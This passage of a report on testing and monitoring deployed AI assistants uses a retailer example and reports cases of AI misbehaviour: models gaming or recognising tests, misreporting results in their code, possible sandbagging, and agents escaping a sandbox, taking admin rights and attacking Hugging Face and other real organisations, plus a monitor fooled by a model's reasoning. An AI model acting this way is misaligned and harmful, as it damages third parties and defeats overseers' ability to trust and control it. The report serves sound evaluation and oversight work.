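A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

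This measures what models can recognise when somebody asks, so Li and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The result also depends on the sample. The identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in ratings, though it should have made no difference. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely wrote that they were being tested, but this is a lower limit, because a model may notice without writing it down. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

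It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing models' internal sense of being tested shifted their behaviour, in different directions for different models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

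Two results from November 2026 seem to conflict. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that simply telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. Fable 5.1's cheating fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

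The models and tasks were different, and peralice calls the result very tentative. The added line also revealed that the test measured behaviour, not only that there was a test. That fits Hsu and Arnesen's other finding, that telling agents the correct purpose of a test raised their success rates substantially and telling them a wrong one lowered them. Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better, since all six models in their study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

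Developers don't yet report everything a deployer would want to know about such testing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal evidence linked test awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

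The retailer's engineer can at least avoid obvious clues, such as a customer called Test User with order number 12345. He should base test messages on real ones, keeping the spelling mistakes but changing the personal details. He can then mix twenty test conversations with twenty real ones and ask a model to pick out the tests. If it does so easily, he should rewrite them.

### When elicitation can bound a risk

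When testers fail to bring out an ability, a manager wants to know whether customers will fail too. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out the conditions under which they would. It treats a capability evaluation as a way to find an upper limit on the harm in a particular deployment. For the retailer, that could be the maximum number of improper refunds in a month. Testers choose a similar task, get the best performance they can from the model and extrapolate to the deployment.

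The testers stand in for the people who might misuse the system, so they need to be at least as capable as those people. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent, but not than the whole open-source community. Two engineers at a furniture shop can't match the effort of thousands of customers who share tricks online, but the engineers know how the refund software works and can see every tool call.

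Testers also use the model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in real use, where something might prompt behaviour that never appeared in the tests. Redwood Research argues that testers who rely on prompting should list the reasons the model might underperform, show that its training to be helpful would have removed most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely. If they can't, they should fine-tune the model on the task itself. This works only if a model that would underperform in the final test also underperforms during fine-tuning, the training penalises it for underperforming, and the penalty removes the behaviour.

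Each of these conditions can fail. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the training doesn't address the underperformance. People may also be unable to demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. On one benchmark of AI research, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate people might make them worse. And a model that never tries a good strategy during reinforcement learning is never rewarded for it.

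Password-locked models can't show whether a method would find an ability that nobody has listed, because they test only whether it recovers an ability that researchers have already seen. When Redwood Research wrote the essay, it doubted that models could underperform selectively. That doubt is less reassuring after the results for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has shown that Astra acted strategically, but its poor work was concentrated in one subject, and general training is least likely to remove that kind of underperformance.

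The reply is that a bound can be useful without being certain. Redwood Research itself accepts imperfect elicitation if there is a safety margin, and thinks companies can simplify the argument for now as long as they do so openly. In its simplest form:

planning rate = best rate found + margin for what the testers missed

Suppose the retailer's testers get an improper refund in 2 per cent of attempts, and estimates from earlier rounds of testing were too low by up to 8 percentage points. The retailer therefore plans for 10 per cent. If it expects 500 attempts a month at up to 200 euros each, it could lose up to 10,000 euros a month. It may then lower the limit in the payment software, and it doesn't need to know the model's true ceiling to decide that.

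The margin comes from past mistakes, however, so an entirely new kind of ability could exceed it.

### Checking a supposed discovery

A wide search produces false alarms even when each test is fairly accurate. Suppose a scientist model writes 1,000 tasks, and the assistant has an unexpected ability on 20 of them. The judge correctly passes 90 per cent of those, or 18, and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the other 980, or 49. Only 18 of the 67 passes are real discoveries. If the engineer retests those 67 with fresh items and the errors are independent, about 16 real discoveries and 2 or 3 false ones remain. Errors often aren't independent, because the same judge may misunderstand the same kind of task twice. A person or a different model should therefore mark the second round.

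Repeating a task makes a lucky pass less likely but doesn't rule it out. Under the 60 per cent rule that Lu and colleagues used, a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would still pass at least three of five attempts 16 per cent of the time. The task itself may also be faulty. In one of the successes they showcase, GPT-4o had to work out a solid from three views. Read literally, the front view makes the solid 7 units high and the side view makes it 5, so it is hard to say what a right answer would be.

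If the assistant seems to spot fraudulent damage claims, the engineer should also test an older, weaker model and a crude rule, such as "the longest message is the fraud", on the same claims. If they do as well as the assistant, the task is easy or the examples contain an accidental clue.

The model may also have seen the answer during training. Lu and colleagues searched the web for every example they presented, but a search can miss copies that are no longer online. Changing the names, numbers and order of the facts also helps. To catch cheating, the engineer should read the programs and tool records, not just the model's description of them. peralice at first thought the automatic graders were wrongly flagging Fable 5.2 for cheating, because its explanations sounded honest, but the numbers in its code turned out to differ from those it had reported.

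A claim from April 2023 shows why training data matter. The American television programme 60 Minutes reported that a Google AI program had adapted to Bengali, although it had not been trained to know the language. James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the programme that it could translate Bengali after a little prompting in the language. Critics, including the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, pointed to Google's paper on its PaLM model, which listed Bengali as about 0.026 per cent of the training text. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so roughly 200 million of them were Bengali.

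Google replied that PaLM had learned only to continue text in Bengali and other languages, and that nobody had trained it specifically to translate. The claim that viewers heard was therefore wrong, but the model could still do something useful that its developers had not set out to teach it. Even this narrower claim needs qualifying, because web pages often print a text beside its translation, and Google researchers later found more than 30 million translated pairs in PaLM's training data. To find out how much the Bengali text mattered, somebody would have to train a similar model without it and test both models on new sentences.

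### A week of testing at the retailer

The software firm and the retailer could share this plan. Each would provide one engineer for five days, and the refund clerk would help for one day. The budget is based on the same 50 cents a run as before, 2 euros for runs with a much higher token limit, and 10 cents for each task that the scientist proposes, which is roughly what Lu and colleagues paid per round.

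| Day | Work | Runs | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Fill a copy of the order and payment software with realistic invented customers; list the tools and permissions; write 20 tasks from them | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | Three people explore without a script, writing predictions first | 150 | 75 |
| Wednesday | A scientist model proposes 300 tasks; the engineers keep 60 and run them, with Monday's 20, five times each | 400 | 230 |
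| Thursday | Retry 30 failed tasks five times with a higher token limit; run 20 tasks under two descriptions, five times each | 350 | 400 |
| Friday | Check ten possible discoveries with ten fresh items each, three times, on the assistant and a comparison model | 600 | 300 |

The runs cost about 1,000 euros, and the eleven days of staff time cost another 4,400 at 400 euros a day, so saving on tokens matters much less than choosing good tasks. The scientist can be one of the cheaper current models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, for example, presents both as faster and more affordable than Astra. The scientist should preferably come from a different developer than the assistant's model, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

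If the engineers have only one day, they should test the combinations of tools that move money or expose customers' data. They should change a dangerous permission as soon as they find it, without waiting for Friday's checks, because leaving a refund tool open may do much more harm than a false alarm. On Friday afternoon, they should write down what nobody tried, such as other languages or photographs, so that the next person doesn't assume the model lacks an ability that nobody tested.

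## What records of real use can and cannot show

After a week of testing, the retailer's engineers have tried a few hundred tasks. Customers will try thousands of others, in wordings and languages the staff wouldn't think of. A good record of those conversations can reveal abilities that the tests missed, but only if a customer happened to use them.

### What to keep

A chat transcript is not enough. If a customer splits a large refund into five small ones in separate chats, each chat looks ordinary on its own. To see what happened, staff need four kinds of record:

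| What to record | What staff can notice with it |
|---|---|
| The whole session, with a code that links all sessions by the same customer | A job spread over several requests or several chats |
| Every tool call, with its inputs and the tool's reply | A tool used for something new, such as a program that ranks customers by spending |
| The outcome, including money paid, orders changed and any employee who stepped in | Whether the assistant finished the job that its reply described |
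| The model that wrote each reply, with the instructions, token budget and date | Whether a new behaviour began with a model swap or a change of settings |

Detailed records also let a company replay old sessions with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used Codex, its programming agent. A second model simulated the tools' replies. A third model then compared a real and a simulated version of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the program code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network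 services.

The retailer's equivalent of the old program code is the customer's order as it stood when the customer wrote. The order database will have changed by the time anyone replays the session, so the harness should save the result of each lookup.

### How to search it

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week. Staff can't read them all, but software can group them by topic, so that a new group such as "letters to landlords" stands out. Software can also list every sequence of tools the assistant has used and flag any new one. With three tools there are only 27 possible three-step sequences, so one that first appears after a few months is worth checking.

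Software can also pick out sessions that are unusually long, use unusually many tools or end unusually well. Staff tend to look at failures, but a new ability may first appear as a success on a kind of request that used to fail. Finally, a model can read every session and answer questions about it.

Companies often set up model-based reviewers to catch mistakes. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed teams whose reviewing model gives each response a confidence score. Responses with low scores go to an expert, along with a random sample of those with high scores. A correct and fluent answer that reveals a new ability would probably get a high score, so an expert would see it only if it fell into the random sample. If that sample is 2 per cent and the ability appears in ten sessions, there is about an 18 per cent chance that an expert sees at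 least one of them.

The log also usually holds only one attempt at each request. If the assistant has a 20 per cent chance of completing an unusual job and one customer asks for it, the log will probably show a failure. The engineer can rerun some of these requests on the copy of the payment software. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding missed failures, using the first results and the similarities between prompts to choose which lightly tested prompts to run again.

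### Clio, step by step

Customers may not want the retailer's staff to read their conversations at all. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use its chat product without having employees read the raw text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes certain attributes, or "facets", such as the task the user asked for, leaving out private details. Ordinary code counts others, such as the number of turns.
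2. Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then sorts the conversations into groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each one to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
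4. The system arranges what may be thousands of groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by another facet, such as the share of requests the model refused.

Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such a system might leak private information, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a group.

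In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 per cent into the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at that rate the retailer could process a week's conversations for about $5.

In October 2024, after releasing a model that could operate a computer, Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of sessions in which the model had done so. Anthropic had tested the model for risks but didn't expect its tests to have covered them all. Its safety staff used the results to adjust their safeguards and act against some accounts. In another case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be working together.

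For safety investigations like these, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised employees trace results back to accounts. The retailer would have to decide whether to do the same. Suppose twelve customers a week discover that the assistant writes good legal letters. With a minimum of 50, every weekly report would leave that group out. An analysis of three months of conversations would include it, because the group would then have about 150 members. But it would still leave out a single customer who does something remarkable, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for such rare cases and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

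The choice of facet matters too. If the software groups conversations by what the customer asked for, a session that starts with a question about a late delivery and ends with the assistant writing a working program may be grouped with the late deliveries. The retailer could add a facet for anything the assistant did that a customer-service clerk would not normally do.

### When a sample shows nothing

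Suppose an employee reads n randomly chosen sessions and sees no sign of some behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in a share r of all sessions, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For small r, the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

r ≈ 3 / n

The retailer's employee reads twenty conversations a week, or 1,040 a year. If she sees nothing odd all year, the upper bound is 3 / 1,040, or about 0.29 per cent. With 520,000 conversations a year, the behaviour could still have occurred in up to 1,500 of them.

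Rarer behaviours need far larger samples. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the figures are:

| Sessions examined | Expected occurrences | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |

A test of 1,000 sessions would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, but a product with a million sessions would produce it about ten times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that, because people use these models so much, events that nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards.

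The 3/n rule also depends on assumptions that seldom hold exactly. The sample has to be random, and the reader has to notice the behaviour every time. If she notices it half the time, the bound doubles. The system has to stay the same, so the count restarts after a model swap. Sessions must not affect one another, but customers share tricks online, so a refund trick might be absent from the record for a year and then appear in 200 chats in one weekend.

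Staff who know what they are looking for may not need a sample. For example, they can search the payment records for customers with several refunds in one week, which covers every session with little effort. The number of sessions to check is a problem mainly when someone has to read a conversation to recognise the behaviour.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A company can sometimes estimate the rate of a behaviour it has not yet seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the request produces the behaviour. A request that has never produced the behaviour in testing may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. A large deployment will include some requests with higher probabilities than any in the test, and the method predicts how high they will be.

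The researchers first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests that among the highest scores, ψ often has a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of the score's rarity. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 ways of asking for an improper refund. The top 1 in 100 have at least a 0.01 per cent chance of working, and the best of all has a 0.1 per cent chance. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. On a straight line it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase:

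| Number of requests | Chance that the best one works |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, mostly with Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

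A factor of ten is a wide margin for a company deciding how much to set aside for losses, but a forecast that rough may be enough to decide whether to cap refunds. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, so the method's accuracy over millions or billions of requests is also extrapolated. The method also assumes that future requests will be the same kind as the tested ones. Fraudsters who change their approach after each failure would break that assumption.

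*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses estimates for individual requests to forecast the worst case among untested requests. A newer method, described in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), estimates the rates of failures that fine-tuning has made rare. The researchers trained a small model to write code that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. Usually, neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one failed in 2,000 runs, so the runs could not establish their failure rates or show whether the training had helped.

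Their solution is to make the failure common, measure it, and calculate back. For each possible next token they combine the probabilities from the two models:

log p(α) = log p(original) + α · [log p(original) − log p(fine-tuned)] + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 push the model further from what it learned in fine-tuning. At α = 4.5, the code failed in 124 of 1,024 runs. The researchers use the token probabilities in those failures to work out how quickly the failure rate changes with α, and from that they estimate the rates at 0 and −1.

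Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates measured directly. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Measuring such rates by direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of runs. The retailer's software firm could use the method if it has the weights of both models, but a company that only rents a model normally can't get the full token probabilities the method needs.

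Both methods also work only for behaviour that someone has already defined. They could estimate how often the assistant will give an improper refund, but they could not reveal an ability that nobody has thought of.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Replaying old conversations comes closer to an open search. In the main part of their study, Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other models to count instances of 20 known kinds. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, between August 2025 and March 2026.

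When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that a set of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the replay was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replay was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, because many of them did.

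The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the replay software and the real product. Still, the audit would have revealed the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. That is encouraging for finding unexpected tool use, though it is only one example, and a fairly common one.

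Replays are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. The retailer's engineer could therefore remove personal details from saved conversations and use them to replace many of his invented customers.

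Even a replay of a million conversations would have a 90 per cent chance of missing an event that happens once in 10 million conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that the method loses precision for very rare events. A more basic problem is that the customers in an old record were talking to the old model, so a replay repeats the short questions they had learned to ask that model.

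### What deployers do in practice

Pan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how companies check their systems. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on production or pilot systems.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected results and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparisons of versions given to different users. In the survey, 74 per cent of respondents had people check the agent's outputs, 52 per cent used a model as a judge and 42 per cent used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered that question, so the percentages are rough. The researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks and looked for working deployments, so a typical company may well do less.

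These checks mostly test whether an output is correct. An employee who approves a refund needs to know whether this customer should get this amount, and has no reason to consider what else the assistant can do. Most of the systems also had little opportunity to show new abilities, since 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. That limit makes an agent safer, but it also leaves few long tasks in the record of its work.

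Monitoring can be limited even in a heavily regulated field. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 9.0 per cent of the documents contained a prospective post-market study, which is planned in advance and follows a device after it goes on sale. Some manufacturers may have carried out studies that the documents don't mention.

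User reports don't fill this gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. Reports of harm are also unlikely to reveal an ability that has not yet harmed anyone.

### What NIST's categories cover

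In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The last column of this table describes how each category might reveal a new ability at the furniture retailer.

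| Category | What it asks | How it might reveal a new ability |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | If staff also investigate results that are better than expected |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Through unusually long sessions or high token use |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent and its output good | If staff study what customers use it for |
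| Security | Whether it resists attack and misuse | If somebody abuses the ability |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | If the ability breaks a rule that staff check |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it promotes human flourishing | Only after many people have used the ability |

Such a search fits best in the first category, whose definition includes measuring capabilities. But that category's guiding question is "Does the system continue to work as intended?", and the retailer could truthfully answer yes while the assistant was also writing programs for customers. Most of the difficulties listed under the category concern decline, such as how to detect "performance degradation and drift".

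Rao and colleagues discuss unexpected model behavior only briefly and give it no category of its own. One of their reasons for monitoring is to track unforeseen outputs, and some workshop participants asked how to monitor emerging capabilities that affect security.

Several of the gaps they identify would make a new ability harder to notice. Companies lack trusted guidelines on what to monitor and how. They make too little use of telemetry, the data software automatically sends back about its use. Their logs are also scattered across different systems. At the retailer, for example, the harness would hold the conversations, the payment software would hold the refunds, and only the hosting provider may know exactly which model replied. Attaching the same session number to all three records would solve much of that problem.

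Participants also wanted performance baselines, with thresholds that trigger a review when results move too far from them. The retailer can set such thresholds for improvements as well as declines. If the share of long complaints that the assistant resolves without help jumps from 20 to 60 per cent in a month, somebody should find out why, even though the change is welcome.

### What nobody asked for or looked for

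For a new ability to come to light in the record, a customer has to ask for it, the assistant has to succeed, and a reviewer has to notice:

rate of sightings = a · c · s

How often a reviewer sees an ability in the records depends on how often customers ask for something that needs it, how often the assistant then succeeds, and how often the reviewer recognises the success. If a customer asks for a program in 1 session in 10,000, the assistant succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the reviewer notices half the successes, the reviewer will notice one success per 25,000 sessions on average.

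The 3/n rule bounds only the product of the three. A year without a sighting may mean that the assistant can't write programs, or that no furniture customer has wanted one. If a is zero, the record is compatible with any value of c, however many sessions the retailer keeps. The engineer can learn about c only by giving the assistant the task himself.

He can measure s more directly. He takes 20 testing-week sessions in which the assistant did something unexpected, mixes them with ordinary ones and gives them all to the reviewer without labels. If she or the reviewing model picks out 12 of the 20, s is about 60 per cent for that kind of session. It may be much lower for behaviour unlike anything in the sample.

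A reviewer told to look for rudeness and large refunds will mostly find those. The retailer could give a second reviewer a short description of what staff believe the assistant can do, and ask for anything that contradicts it. This will produce false alarms, so a person should check each reported contradiction against the tool calls and payment records. If the retailer keeps the sessions, staff can also search them again when they learn of something new to look for, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with old transcripts.

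## Cases in which unexpected abilities came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its old transcripts and found that its models had also broken into the systems of real organisations, in one case as early as January.

Nearly all the well-documented cases come from developers and testers, often with safeguards switched off. A deployer such as a furniture retailer would not run its assistant that way, so the cases are a poor guide to how often unexpected abilities appear in ordinary use. They are better evidence of how organisations discover, or fail to discover, what their systems are doing, because developers keep detailed records and some have published them.

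A surprising action doesn't always reveal an unexpected ability. If the retailer's assistant deleted the order database, staff might be surprised that it had the skill to do so (ability), that it did so without being asked (propensity), or that it had the password (access). Most real cases involve more than one of these surprises.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can break into computers by giving them exercises in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested this sandbox and thought it would contain the agents. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone and, on some tasks, without internet access. They could install software from an internal store that ran a commercial program called Artifactory.

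The agents found other uses for the store. On 12 May, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through it, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI cleared the message board when it rebuilt the store in early July, but the agents soon made another. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data.

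METR and Redwood Research reviewed the transcripts for OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and 700 agents that joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises. The reviewers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to pass.

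People at OpenAI noticed parts of this several times. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that its agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
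- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the store, responders found that it had an unauthorised administrator. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to the agents. On 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials found in the agents' files.

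OpenAI traced the attack to its source nine days after the first break-in and about ten weeks after the first note in the store. By then, Hugging Face's report of the attack had been public for four days, and OpenAI could have found the source in its own transcripts. The company accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response. Its explanation of why they didn't has had little outside scrutiny, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

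OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, so some success was expected. But the agents unexpectedly found several previously unknown flaws, combined them and passed the results to one another, so that together they could do more than any one agent could alone.

A model's inclination to use its abilities mattered too. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold, presumably without making it less skilled. A company that rents a model supplies its own harness and instructions, so it can't count on the same reduction.

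The difficulty of the tasks also played a part. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents also had far larger token budgets than OpenAI's customers can get.

OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because the company had used this incident to improve its monitoring for the same behaviour.

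### What Artifactory's maker learned

One welcome consequence was that JFrog learned of previously unknown flaws the agents had found in Artifactory, which it makes and sells to other businesses. The agents used the first flaw on 26 June to gain administrator rights. OpenAI's responders found the evidence on 5 July and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. The agents later found more flaws, and JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce them and check the repairs.

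This is the clearest example of an unexpected ability among these cases. OpenAI had put an ordinary commercial product in the sandbox for convenience, and the agents found faults in it that its maker had missed. OpenAI has since used its own models to look for weaknesses in its most important systems.

JFrog's customers benefited from the repairs, but Hugging Face bore some of the harm. Fixing the first flaw did not contain the agents, because they had found another way onto the internet by 8 July. A software maker could learn about such flaws without a break-in by asking a model to examine its code under supervision.

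### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that hacking exercises built by Anthropic's partner Irregular were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had believed there was no connection and said so in its instructions to the models.

Three models broke into real organisations. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company's online application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

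Anthropic discovered three intrusions by AI models only when it searched past test runs. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and covered 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found all three incidents, the earliest from April. It contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

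The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 96 per cent chance of missing all six. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Its coverage was weakest for tests run by outside partners.

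Anthropic relied on an AI agent for the large search, which left out a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A retailer that searches its own logs should first check that it has all of them, including those held by its software firm or hosting provider.

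At first, the incidents seemed surprising mainly because of what the models had access to. The three models used basic techniques, so Anthropic learned little about their abilities, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also wrote that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed they were in a simulation.

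Anthropic later withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it rested on what the models had written about their own beliefs. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and made it clearer that the targets were real, its behaviour didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when researchers reran the same situation. The incidents were possible because the models had access, but much of what they did with that access came from their propensities.

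In an artificial version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation.

Anthropic has since built software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It also asks testing partners to verify that internet access is blocked, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and tell the model which systems it may access. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless.

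### A tester that had not built the models

AISI's position was closer to the retailer's because it was running other companies' models in its own environment. It had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. AISI had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models, but its *Incident Report* says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

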